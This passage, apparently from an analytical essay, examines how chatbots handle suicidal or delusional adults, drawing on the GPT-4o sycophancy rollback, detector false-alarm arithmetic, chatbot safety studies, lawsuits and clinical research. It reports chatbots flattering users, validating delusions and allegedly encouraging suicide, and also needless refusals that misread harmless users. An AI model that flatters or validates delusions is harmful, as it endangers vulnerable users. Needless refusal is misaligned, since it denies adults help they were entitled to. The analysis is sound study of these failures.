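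That is close to the request in case A, but the woman's suicidal thoughts would probably count as a sign of risk, so the permission may not apply to her. Claude would have to judge whether it is enough that her thoughts are passive and long-standing, that she has a therapist and that she has no plan. In case B, the constitution's general guidance would apply, and its warnings against flattery and its emphasis on long-term wellbeing are both reasons to decline to endorse the mission.

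Anthropic says explicitly that too much caution has drawbacks. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to avoid lecturing them or adding needless warnings. When a legal activity would endanger only the person asking, it wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally to lean towards autonomy. It also wants Claude to avoid serving a person's short-term impulses to the detriment of their long-term interests. These two aims conflict when an adult is suicidal, and Anthropic leaves much of the weighing to Claude.

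OpenAI defends its more explicit approach by arguing that written rules let the public tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy. This would help the woman in case A, who could point out that the hotline instruction is at the User level. A model with more discretion might understand her better, but she would find it harder to predict its behaviour or show that it got her case wrong. The approaches differ in degree, since OpenAI also relies on judgement to decide when a referral is appropriate.

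### Why some rules resist user approval

Developers could in principle let users' reactions decide how these protections work. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further by scoring its replies and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from paid raters, other software, or users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

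A click records how someone felt when they read the reply. The man in case B would probably approve of a chatbot that called his mission important and disapprove of one that told him to go to bed. If many people reward agreement, the model learns to agree with everyone, including people who never clicked anything. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means pleasing users through flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

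On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users quickly noticed that the new version praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that the updated model could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

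OpenAI missed the failure before release partly because the update did well in automated tests and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release was specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. A trial that measures whether people like a model is poorly suited to detecting excessive flattery, because flattery can make people like the model more. By contrast, in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, within a week because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

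The GPT-4o episode is good evidence for the mechanism but much weaker evidence about mental-health protections in particular, because the update changed the model's manner across all subjects and OpenAI did not measure its effect on people in crisis. Still, it gives developers a reason not to let a rule against encouraging delusions weaken whenever users reward responses that encourage them.

Critics can object that this replaces the user's judgement with the developer's. The company decides which approval is healthy and which is a symptom, and the people being judged have little say. A thumbs-down from a man who wants his mission praised looks the same as one from a woman who is tired of hotline numbers, so a company that disregards both will miss a well-founded complaint. A company may also act on some feedback and disregard the rest. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update that reduced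 "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, which it said directly reflected user feedback.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't separate two ways users can influence a rule: collectively, through ratings that gradually change the model for everyone, or individually, by telling the chatbot what they want. The danger of flattery is a reason to protect rules from pooled ratings, but a much weaker reason to ignore an explicit request from one informed adult. OpenAI already treats truthfulness and objectivity this way. Users can override these defaults only by explicit instruction, so that the standards don't gradually change without anyone deciding they should.

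The hotline number in case A could work the same way. OpenAI could prevent approval ratings from training the model to stop giving the referral, and still let the woman decline it. A rule that stays fixed even when she asks to drop it needs another justification, such as doubt about her capacity or the company's unwillingness to take part in a death. In case B, capacity is in real doubt, and the explicit request may itself be a symptom.

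### Why most alarms may be false

A protection that starts only when someone is in danger needs a way to detect danger. A detector's performance is measured by its sensitivity, the share of people in danger whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people not in danger whom it leaves alone. Even when both are high, most flags can be wrong if danger is rare.

A small proportion of ChatGPT users appear to be in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

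If 1,500 of one million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, a detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. The table compares the results for the other 998,500 users at two levels of specificity.

| Per million weekly users | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| People in danger missed | 150 | 150 |
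| Share of flags that are correct | about 12% | about 57% |

At 99% specificity, the detector would raise about seven false alarms for each correct one, or nearly eight million false alarms a week across 800 million users. False alarms dominate because suicidal users are so rare that the 90% of them correctly flagged are far fewer than the 1% of other users wrongly flagged. In a clinic where one patient in five was suicidal, about 96% of the same detector's flags would be correct, so a tool that performs well in a clinic may perform badly in a general-purpose chatbot. For psychosis and mania, with a base rate of 0.07%, only about 6% of flags would be correct at 99% specificity and 39% at 99.9%.

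The detector rates in this calculation are assumptions chosen to show the effect, and OpenAI's may be better or worse. The base rate is also uncertain, because OpenAI produced it with imperfect detection. If 0.15% were simply the share of users that a detector flagged, the detector's specificity would have to be at least about 99.85%, since at any lower specificity false alarms alone would exceed 0.15% of users. Even with a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 90%, two-thirds of the flags would be false and the true rate would be nearer 0.06%. OpenAI's estimate may be closer to the truth if it corrected for such errors, but people who hide their intentions or express them indirectly would raise the true figure.

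How often a user gets a false alarm also depends on whether the company runs its detector on every message or once per person per week. If each harmless message had a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a false alarm, and the errors were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless messages in a week would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors probably cluster, so a person who uses dark humour or has a long psychiatric history may trigger false alarms repeatedly while other people never do. The woman in case A could get one every night, at least if the detector is looking for planning or intent.

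A second check can help. Suppose the chatbot responds to a flag by asking whether the person has a plan, and the answer correctly identifies 90% of those in danger and 90% of those who are not. A flag that was 12% likely to be correct would become about 55% likely after a worrying answer. But some people in danger would deny having a plan, so the share of people in danger whom the two checks identify would fall from 90% to 81%. These figures optimistically assume that the errors of the two checks are unrelated, but a person who hides a plan from a direct question may also have worded the first message carefully. Still, asking takes little effort, and it treats the person as someone who can explain their own situation.

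### How certain a chatbot should be before it acts

A flag that is usually wrong can still justify a response, provided that the response does a lot of good when the danger is real and little harm when it is not. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the benefit of acting in a real case, and C the cost of acting in a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

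p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that acting in a real case does 50 units of good. If an unnecessary one-line referral does one unit of harm, the probability that the case is real must be at least 1/51, or about 2%, to justify it. Ending the chat unnecessarily might do 20 units of harm, because it cuts someone off from a conversation they wanted, so it would require a probability of at least 20/70, or about 29%. A flag that is 12% likely to be correct therefore supports the referral but not ending the chat. A flag that is 57% likely to be correct would support either.

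The same numbers don't justify attaching a referral to every conversation. A random user has a 0.15% chance of showing signs of suicidal planning, far below the 2% threshold. A referral needs some evidence of danger first, though that evidence can be quite weak.

The calculation is most useful for showing which assumption a disagreement depends on. For instance, it assumes that ending the chat has the same benefit as a referral, which may be too high because closing a conversation with a suicidal person may do no good at all. If the benefit were 10 units instead of 50, the threshold would rise to 67%, and if ending the chat made matters worse, no level of certainty would justify it.

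The values also differ between people. The woman in case A already knows the hotline number, so showing it again may bring her little benefit even on a bad night, and she dislikes seeing it enough to have asked for its removal. If the benefit is 10 and the harm is 2, the threshold for repeating the referral would be about 17%, so a 12% flag would fall below it. The chatbot would then have reason to leave the number out until she said something more worrying. For the man in case B, the threshold is low because another suggestion to rest does little harm if he is well and could help a great deal if he is manic.

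A company may include its own interests in the calculation. If it fears a lawsuit after a death much more than complaints from people it has cut off, it will act as if B were much larger. If B were 500, a probability of only about 4% would justify ending the chat, and a 12% flag would easily exceed that. This is one way the fear of liability that Kaveladze and colleagues described could lead even developers who understand the false-alarm problem to use blanket refusals. Legal duties can have a similar effect by requiring a referral regardless of how valuable the company thinks it is.

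Shiffrin would probably reject the formula altogether, because it gives an insult to a competent adult a numerical value that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Cholbi would find it more acceptable if C included the intrusion as well as the annoyance. Either way, the company currently chooses the numbers, and that choice is a moral judgement.

### What tests of chatbots have found

Published tests have not yet measured the sensitivity and specificity of the systems that monitor ChatGPT conversations. Most of them examine chatbots' replies, which provide some evidence about detection because a chatbot that misses the danger usually answers as if there were none.

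Explicit statements of risk are easier for models to handle. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental-health datasets, covering suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance use and risky behaviour. Another language model scored the replies on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate, after the researchers had compared candidate scoring models with human experts. Several models responded fairly reliably to explicit disclosures. Two of the five, gpt-5-nano and deepseek-v3.2-exp, produced very few harmful replies, while the other three had much higher rates.

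All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly, relied on formulaic replies and often misread the user's situation. The assumed sensitivity of 90% may therefore be realistic for someone who states a plan but much too high for someone who only hints at one. A company can catch more hints by lowering the detector's threshold, but it will then flag more people like the woman in case A.

The test gave each model a single message, so the models could not use earlier messages to interpret a hint. In a real exchange, the history might reveal the danger, as four days of messages at all hours might in case B. It might also make matters worse if the chatbot has spent those days agreeing with the person. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues could not observe either effect, and they tested the models without the additional software used in consumer apps.

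*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that chatbots agreed reasonably well with clinicians about very low and very high risk but did not reliably distinguish the levels in between. In one of the studies, three chatbots answered 30 questions about suicide 100 times each. They refused the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, but below that level the chance of a direct answer did not fall significantly as the risk rose. This weakness is a problem for case A, because passive suicidal thoughts without a plan fall in the range where a chatbot most needs to make fine distinctions.

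Chatbots both underestimated and overestimated risk. An early version of ChatGPT badly underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt in a written case. In a study of cases about military veterans, chatbots rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, which gave it perfect sensitivity but no specificity. A general-purpose chatbot that did the same would overwhelm hospitals and frighten many people who were in no danger. Another study in the review tested 29 commercial chatbot agents, and none met its criteria for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis.

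These results deserve somewhat less weight because many of the models are now old and several studies used invented cases. The human standard is also lower than it may appear. Elbarbary and colleagues cite earlier research in which traditional risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. Recognising a plan that someone has just described is easier than predicting what that person will do next month, and a fair test of a chatbot should distinguish between the two.

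### Consumer apps and other ways of reaching a model

The same model can behave quite differently depending on how a person reaches it. Most people use the company's own app or website. Developers use an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive a reply. Many mental-health apps, games and educational tools use a model this way, and their users often don't know which one.

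In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' replies through APIs and consumer apps. In March 2026, they put each of 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 100 times by each route, collecting 30,000 replies. Thirteen clinicians had previously rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The researchers measured how often the chatbots gave a direct answer, meaning specific information or guidance on the question.

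| Questions | Direct answers in consumer apps | Direct answers through APIs |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 62.2% | 77.4% |
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |

The relative gap between the apps and the API was widest where a direct answer could do the most harm. This may be because the consumer apps add instructions, filters or standard refusals that the API lacks, but the comparison cannot show which of these is responsible. The pattern also did not hold for every company. Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often in its app (76.7%) than through the API (71.0%).

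Direct answers are not always harmful. Some of the questions asked for statistics, and others asked what someone with suicidal thoughts should do. For advice questions, a reply that recommended contacting a crisis line could count as direct, while a refusal that gave only a link could count as indirect. The apps' lower overall rate of direct answers therefore reflects both useful caution and refusals that may leave a person worse off. The lower rate is easier to see as protective for the very-high-risk questions.

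Fixed protections can also be far from absolute. Consumer apps gave direct answers to 138 of the 3,000 very-high-risk requests. Some of those answers may have been harmless, but the chatbots did not treat the same questions the same way every time. A user who gets a refusal one night may get an answer to the same question another night, even though the rules have not changed.

Cantor and colleagues used the API with no system instructions, where the models allowed it, and expected that apps with their own instructions would usually fall between the two sets of results. An adult who finds ChatGPT too cautious and moves to a smaller app might therefore avoid an unwanted hotline message but also lose a protection against dangerous answers, perhaps without knowing it.

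## The clinical case for limits that hold when an adult objects

Clinicians who defend fixed limits think that losing a protection against dangerous answers matters because suicidal people who are denied one method usually don't remain suicidal and find another.

1. A suicidal crisis is often short, even in someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years.
2. What a person wants at the height of it may differ from what she wanted the day before and will want the day after.
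3. Delaying an attempt, or putting the means further out of reach, gives the crisis time to pass.
4. Most people who survive a crisis do not later die by suicide.
5. A limit that ends when the person objects may therefore fail when she most needs it, because the objection can be part of the crisis.

Smartphone surveys, hospital follow-ups and studies of bridges support much of the clinical case. Almost none of this research involved a chatbot, and the conclusion about limits is an inference from it.

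### How long a crisis lasts

*Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, 2023) tracked 105 adults who had thought about suicide in the past week. For 42 days, they answered phone surveys about how strongly they wanted to kill themselves and how strongly they intended to, sometimes hours apart and sometimes every ten minutes for an hour. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average. Surveys spaced hours apart made these periods look much longer, giving an estimate of 9.5 hours for severe suicidal desire, compared with 1.4 hours from the ten-minute surveys.

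In the study's model, the average spell of severe intent lasted an estimated 2.9 hours. This type of model assumes that the chance of leaving the state is constant over time, so the share of spells still going after t hours is e^(−t/2.9). Half would end within about two hours and 94% within eight. That is a strong argument for delay, although some of these people would have dropped only to moderate intent, and severe intent can return the same night. Participants answered only 39% of the surveys on average, and if they tended to ignore their phones in their worst hours, the study may have missed some of the longest spells.

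A person's current intent helped to predict later intent for only two or three hours, while current desire helped to predict later desire for about 20 hours. This fits the woman in case A, whose wish to be dead keeps returning without any intent to act. It also means that her statement at 2 a.m. that she has no plan is weak evidence about her intent at 5 a.m.

Other research supports the view that these wishes are unstable. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 studies that questioned people in real time, found that suicidal thinking varied substantially. According to one theory described in *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, a wish to die and a wish to live compete, and the balance can shift quickly under strain. Some people also experience the thoughts as intrusive and beyond their control, as reflected in the title of a 2024 interpretive study,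 *I don't wanna die, but my brain insists that I should*. Someone in that state who tells a chatbot to stop offering help may be expressing only one of two conflicting wishes.

But people do have some insight into their own suicidal thinking. Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, asked 94 adults each night to predict the next day's suicidal thoughts on a scale from 0 to 10. Their predictions of intent were exactly right on 57% of days, too high on 28% and too low on 15%. Many people usually report no intent at all, which makes exact predictions easier. Still, the results support taking the woman in case A seriously when she describes her usual pattern, and checking again if the conversation changes. The tendency to overestimate also supports the clinicians' argument, because a person who expects tomorrow to be worse than it will be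 has a mistaken reason to act tonight.

### What happens to people who survive

In the best-known follow-up, from 1978, Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves at the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Seiden concluded that people stopped at the bridge do not inevitably go on to kill themselves somewhere else.

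Later studies of people who reached hospital found similar results. A 2002 review by Owens and colleagues covered 90 studies of patients who had harmed themselves. Between 0.5% and 2% died by suicide within a year and more than 5% after nine years, according to the summary in *Suicide Attempt as a Risk Factor for Completed Suicide* (2016). About 15% harmed themselves again within a year and survived. In *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (2022), Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues combined 41 studies and found that 2.8% of people had died by suicide one year after an attempt, 5.6% after five years and 7.4% after ten, which means more than nine in ten had not died by suicide a decade later.

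These figures make survival look more likely than it is, because they start with people who survived. *Suicide Attempt as a Risk Factor for Completed Suicide* followed 1,490 residents of one Minnesota county from their first known attempt. Of the 81 who died by suicide, 48 died in that first attempt, so a study of survivors would have missed 59% of the deaths. This strengthens the case for prevention, since many people never get the second chance that Seiden's subjects had.

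The risk of suicide also continues after the crisis. In the Minnesota study, 27 of the 33 survivors who later killed themselves did so within a year. Large combined 115 studies of people leaving emergency departments and general hospital wards after suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The suicide rate was 851 per 100,000 person-years in the first year, compared with 483 over the whole follow-up. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* found that deaths continued to accumulate over 37 years of follow-up. An interruption may get a person through the immediate crisis, but many will need help for much longer.

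Some survivors received treatment, so the passing of the crisis may not explain all of the survival. In Minnesota, survivors with a psychiatric follow-up appointment had about one-fifth the odds of later suicide of survivors without one. The researchers did not assign the appointments at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

The follow-ups show that people who survive a suicidal crisis usually stay alive, which makes prevention very valuable if it works. They don't show whether a chatbot's refusal or referral saves lives. Someone physically stopped Seiden's subjects, and the hospital patients had already hurt themselves, whereas most people who mention suicide to a chatbot have not.

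### Barriers and refusals

Research on barriers comes closer to testing a fixed protection, because a barrier stays in place even when a person wants it removed. Workers finished installing safety nets at the Golden Gate Bridge in January 2024. Suicides there had averaged 2.48 a month from 2000 to mid-2018 and fell 73%, to 0.67 a month, in the year after completion, according to BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers*. The local broadcaster KTVU reported eight deaths in 2024 and four in 2025 (*Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in*).

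Barriers might only move suicides elsewhere, a possibility the Golden Gate researchers could not test. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide* cites a study of a Washington bridge where deaths fell to zero after a barrier went up, with no statistically significant rise at a neighbouring bridge. When the authorities in Auckland removed a barrier, deaths there rose fivefold. *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge* reports that deaths on a South Korean bridge fell from 3.3 to 0.9 a year after a barrier went up, and that fewer people in danger came to the site. The numbers at single bridges are small, so a modest shift to other places could go unnoticed, but such a shift is unlikely to have cancelled out the whole benefit everywhere.

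A chatbot's refusal to give suicide instructions is like a partial barrier on a bridge, because the person can rephrase the question, open another chatbot or search the web. Cantor and colleagues also found that consumer apps sometimes answered even the most dangerous questions. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means* examined partial barriers at four bridges and found that deaths fell by 63% at one and 74% at another but did not change significantly at the other two. A refusal may be worth having even if determined people can get round it, because a two-hour crisis may pass before the person does so.

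The comparison gives much less support to compulsory crisis referrals. A hotline number does not physically prevent an attempt. Like a sign on the bridge, its value depends on whether the person reads it and calls. The comparison also does not justify ending a conversation. At the Golden Gate, trained staff and volunteers still stepped in an average of 11 times a month after the nets were finished, so the barrier was one part of a system that included people.

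### When illness shapes the objection

Illness can also be a reason for a limit to hold outside a suicidal crisis. Some illnesses change the beliefs and priorities a person uses to judge advice, so the illness itself can cause the objection.

In mania, a person has unusually high energy, needs little sleep and often has grand plans. They may feel better than they have in years, which makes advice to rest sound absurd. Lost sleep can make the mania worse, which then reduces sleep further. The man in case B may be in this loop. If so, his confidence that he doesn't need rest is a symptom, and he will object more firmly as he becomes more ill.

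In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality, often through a delusion, a false belief that contrary evidence does not change. Other people's doubts can become part of the delusion. A man who thinks a conspiracy is hiding his mission can take a chatbot's suggestion to see a doctor as proof that the chatbot has joined the conspiracy. He may still reason well from premises no one else shares.

Severe eating disorders are harder cases, because the person may fully understand the medical facts. A woman with anorexia can explain that starvation is damaging her heart and still refuse to eat, because being thin matters more to her than almost anything. Clinicians disagree about whether such a value is truly hers or part of the illness. Starvation can also make thinking more rigid. If she asks a chatbot for help eating less, without warnings, complying would reinforce the illness. That is a good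 reason to refuse that help, but not to treat every decision she makes as a symptom, because she may be able to decide whom to tell about her illness or what to talk about tonight.

In each of these conditions, the capacity tests set out earlier still apply to each decision separately. The clinical concern is only that the usual practice of taking an objection at face value becomes less reliable when the stakes rise.

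### How a long conversation can strengthen a delusion

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, mostly psychiatrists and psychosis researchers, argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) that the danger often lies in the whole conversation. They describe a minority of users who drifted over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. In some cases no single message looked unsafe. The warning signs were lost sleep, compulsive use, withdrawal from other people and attention that narrowed to the chatbot.

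The process can build in small steps. A man tells the chatbot that he keeps noticing a pattern in numbers. The chatbot, trained in part to please, says that this is fascinating. That reply becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next one, so the pattern is now a shared assumption rather than a question. He grows more certain and writes that way, and the chatbot matches him. If the product stores memories, the idea can reappear in a new chat the next day as an established fact about him. By the fourth day he says he has a mission. A filter that examines each message separately may miss the escalation, because each reply goes only slightly beyond the last.

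Chatbot safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer. An analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations, which Morrin and colleagues cite, found that language models performed worse over many turns than in a single one. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chatbot sessions after long ones went wrong.

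Researchers have begun to test directly how chatbots handle delusional conversations. One test, psychosis-bench, takes a chatbot through 12-turn scenarios in which a simulated user's beliefs and requests become steadily more worrying. Another language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 according to whether it brings the user back to reality, goes along with the delusion or amplifies it. The scoring model also rates whether the chatbot helps with something harmful and whether it suggests support. In results for eight models published in 2025, 51 of 128 conversations contained no safety intervention. The better models started with low scores for delusion and harm, kept them low and offered help earlier.

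A second framework, SIM-VAIL, tests chatbots in 30 scenarios of up to ten turns. Each scenario pairs one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania and insecure attachment) with one of six things a user may be seeking, such as confirmation of a belief or help with a risky act. Neither test runs for the hundreds of exchanges that Morrin and colleagues describe in real cases, so a chatbot could pass both and still fail several days into a conversation.

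Companies can reduce the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of conversations up to 40 turns long about suicide and self-harm instructions. The August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies less often as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI ran the test on its own models, and it measured their replies, not what happened to users.

The audits share that gap. They show that chatbots can go along with a delusion, but because the users are simulated, they can't show whether this makes a real person's delusion worse. With real users, it is often unclear whether the heavy chatbot use or the symptoms came first, because someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and so has more hours to chat. Morrin and colleagues propose asking participants after short conversations how certain they feel and whether they would consider contrary evidence.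 They also propose linking donated transcripts to health records, with consent, but warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript.

If risk builds gradually, an adult who reasonably switched a protection off on Monday may be ill by Thursday, with the protection still off. A limit on the chatbot's own conduct, such as never confirming a delusion, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on noticing when the user changed. It also requires nothing of the user. Morrin and colleagues are much less sure about abrupt refusals, which they compare to a psychotherapist walking out of the room, so their evidence favours a chatbot that disagrees but continues the conversation.

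### Lawsuits over the deaths of adults

On 6 November 2025, users and bereaved families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California state courts. Four of the lawsuits involved people who had died by suicide, three of them adults.

| Person | What the lawsuit alleges | Protection at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | ChatGPT encouraged him for hours on the night he died and gave a crisis line only late in the conversation | Refusal to encourage suicide; crisis referral |
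| Joshua Enneking, 26 | He described his plans to ChatGPT and nobody raised an alarm | Alerting someone |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | He came to believe ChatGPT was conscious, and his mental health collapsed | Not reinforcing delusions |

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, a 56-year-old former technology worker, had killed her and then himself. He had posted some of his conversations with ChatGPT. Morrin and colleagues write that the chatbot appeared at several points to validate his belief that she had poisoned him and was secretly watching him. The estate alleges that it deepened those beliefs. In January 2026 the mother of Austin Gordon, 40, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had made death seem comforting to him. Bowen Wan's parents filed their suit over her epilepsy medication only this month.

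OpenAI called the deaths in the November cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. These are civil claims, so the families have to prove that the product was at fault and that the fault caused the death. In a complaint, plaintiffs give only their own account and quote the messages that support it.

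Even so, the transcripts could be valuable evidence. If they are complete and genuine, they can establish whether and when a crisis line appeared and what the chatbot wrote before and after it. They can also show that a stated protection failed in a particular conversation. If the allegations about Shamblin are right, for instance, a referral appeared after hours of replies that worked against it, and adding another hotline number would not have fixed that.

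The lawsuits cannot show how often protections fail, since nobody sues over a conversation that helped, and they cannot easily show what would have happened without the chatbot. They are also weak evidence that companies should override adults more often. Most allege that ChatGPT encouraged users, agreed with them or stayed silent. A company could correct all of that by making its existing limits work, without forcing a referral on anyone who has declined one.

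The Adams case differs because she was not the user and had consented to nothing. A limit that stops a chatbot from confirming a man's belief that his mother is poisoning him protects her as well as him, so even Mill's harm principle could support it. The defence of fixed limits on how chatbots respond to delusions therefore doesn't rest entirely on paternalism, although most people with delusions never harm anyone.

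### What professional bodies advise

In a November 2025 health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps, the American Psychological Association told the public not to use them as a substitute for care from a qualified professional and warned about unhealthy dependence on them. It also called for better research, safeguards for vulnerable people, and work on the shortage of human care that drives many people to chatbots.

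Some clinicians and researchers want regulators to go further. In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) argue that general-purpose chatbots should count as high risk, like medical devices, and that independent scientists should test them for harm before release. They also want a public register where patients, relatives and clinicians can report harm, as they can for medicines. Elbarbary and colleagues call for compulsory clinical validation and oversight by clinicians. Both articles express their writers' views, not the policy of a professional body.

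This advice is mainly about companies and would fit with quite different rules for adults. A regulator could demand proof that a chatbot never encourages suicide and still let the woman in case A decline the hotline number. Independent testing would help her, because a test could count unwanted referrals as harms. The demand for evidence doesn't favour overriding people by default. If anything, it requires whoever designed the protection to show that it works.

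### Whether a benefit to many justifies overriding one

Even if a fixed protection saves lives overall, a critic can object that the woman in case A is one person, with a therapist and a clear request, and that statistics about other people don't give a company authority over her. In the follow-up figures, even among people who have just attempted suicide, about 97 in 100 do not die by suicide in the next year. A restriction on all 100 would mostly affect people who would not have died by suicide that year anyway, and the woman has not made an attempt.

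Public-health researchers can answer that nobody could have identified the three in advance. A net on a bridge also applies to everyone, including a competent adult who has thought carefully about dying, and few people think it wrongs the thousands of other visitors, whom it barely affects. Detaining every visitor overnight for observation might also save lives, but it would plainly be unacceptable. A benefit to many can therefore justify a limit that burdens each person only slightly, and the argument weakens quickly as the burden grows or falls on people who have explained why the limit does not suit them.

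The critic is right, then, that the numbers don't settle how to treat a particular competent person, because they can't establish that she is mistaken about what helps her at 2 a.m. They can still justify a general refusal to supply suicide instructions, which takes away very little that she could reasonably demand from a company.

For her, the clinical evidence supports having the chatbot keep refusing to give instructions and watch for a shift from a familiar wish to die towards an intention to act, though she may not have asked for either. It gives little support to repeating the hotline number while nothing has changed. A suicidal crisis is brief and unstable, but her request to talk without the number is not a wish to die, and granting it does not hasten an attempt.

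The case for holding firm is much stronger for the man in case B, because his objection may itself be a symptom. If the chatbot agrees to stop mentioning sleep and continues discussing the mission, it removes what may be the only disagreement he hears all night. It should keep declining to confirm the mission or help plan it, whatever he says. It is less clear how often it should repeat the advice to rest. Morrin and colleagues caution that interventions that interrupt too much or seem rigid can drive people away, and no study has yet shown that a fourth reminder would persuade a man like him to go to bed.

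## Complaints that refusals condescend and isolate

Adults who feel driven away by a chatbot's interventions have different complaints. Some say it treated them as dangerous when they were not, and others say it told them something they already knew. Some lost a conversation they were relying on, with no warning. The chatbot referred others to help that they could not reach or were afraid of. A more accurate detector would address the first complaint but would not help someone who fears the crisis line.

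### What users and professionals said about refusals

The most detailed evidence comes from *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In August 2025 the researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 were mental-health professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer-support workers. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They counted replies that changed the subject as refusals too.

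Survey participants read accounts of refusals and rated the psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither.

| Ratings | Average |
|---|---|
| By users | 3.64 |
| By professionals | 4.07 |
| Short-term effects, both groups | 3.49 |
| Long-term effects, both groups | 4.07 |

All four averages are close to the midpoint. Users thought the refusals were slightly harmful, and professionals thought they were roughly neutral. Both groups together expected the effects to be worse in the first few hours than in the following days or months. But the participants were guessing about refusals that had happened to other people, and the researchers did not follow anyone over time.

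The gap between users and professionals is 0.43 points, while ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 1.9. If each person had given one rating, the standard error of the gap would be about half a point, larger than the gap. The survey therefore can't establish that the two groups disagree.

The ratings have other limits. Only 13 of the 32 users had received a refusal while seeking support. The researchers based their scenarios on 18 relevant cases from news reports and Reddit posts, which they had narrowed down from 2,791 search results. Most of these cases were negative, because people seldom post about a refusal that suited them. The participants were also volunteers, who may have had unusually strong views. The study is therefore much better evidence of how refusals go wrong than of how often they do.

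Tang and colleagues used the interviews to divide a refusal into five phases.

1. The person forms expectations of the chatbot from the news, friends and earlier conversations.
2. The chatbot treats a message as risky, rightly or wrongly.
3. It words the refusal.
4. It refers the person to other help.
5. The person accepts this, argues, gives up or tries another chatbot.

Most tests of refusals check only whether a model declines the right messages, which is the second phase. The other phases matter because the same refusal can affect people differently. One man came to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles about people who befriended chatbots. A refusal that would only have annoyed someone using it as a search engine made him angry, because he thought friends should be able to discuss anything. Many participants wanted the chatbot to explain its limits before they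 confided in it.

### Being misread as dangerous

One man in the study told a chatbot that one drink now tired him more than a couple had when he was young. He was talking about getting older, but the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt unsupported and watched. The chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side, so he began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it.

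Another participant used ChatGPT partly as a spiritual guide. When she was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer, it said it could not break curses for her, which she had not asked it to do. She found this insulting and blamed the response on Western assumptions about religion.

Some misreadings are unavoidable when danger is rare and detectors are imperfect. Both of these participants wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. One professional said clinicians do this with suicidal thoughts by asking about plans, intent, means and past attempts, and become more concerned with each worrying answer. Another reviewed a case in which someone had asked where to find methamphetamine. She understood why the chatbot disengaged, but she would have asked why the person wanted the drug, since they might have needed it to give a landlord in place of rent.

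Asking users questions has drawbacks. It requires more private information from someone who may already feel watched, and it lets a person with a harmful purpose invent a harmless one. The man who mentioned his drinking accepted that companies need safeguards against such people, though he thought most users were looking for help.

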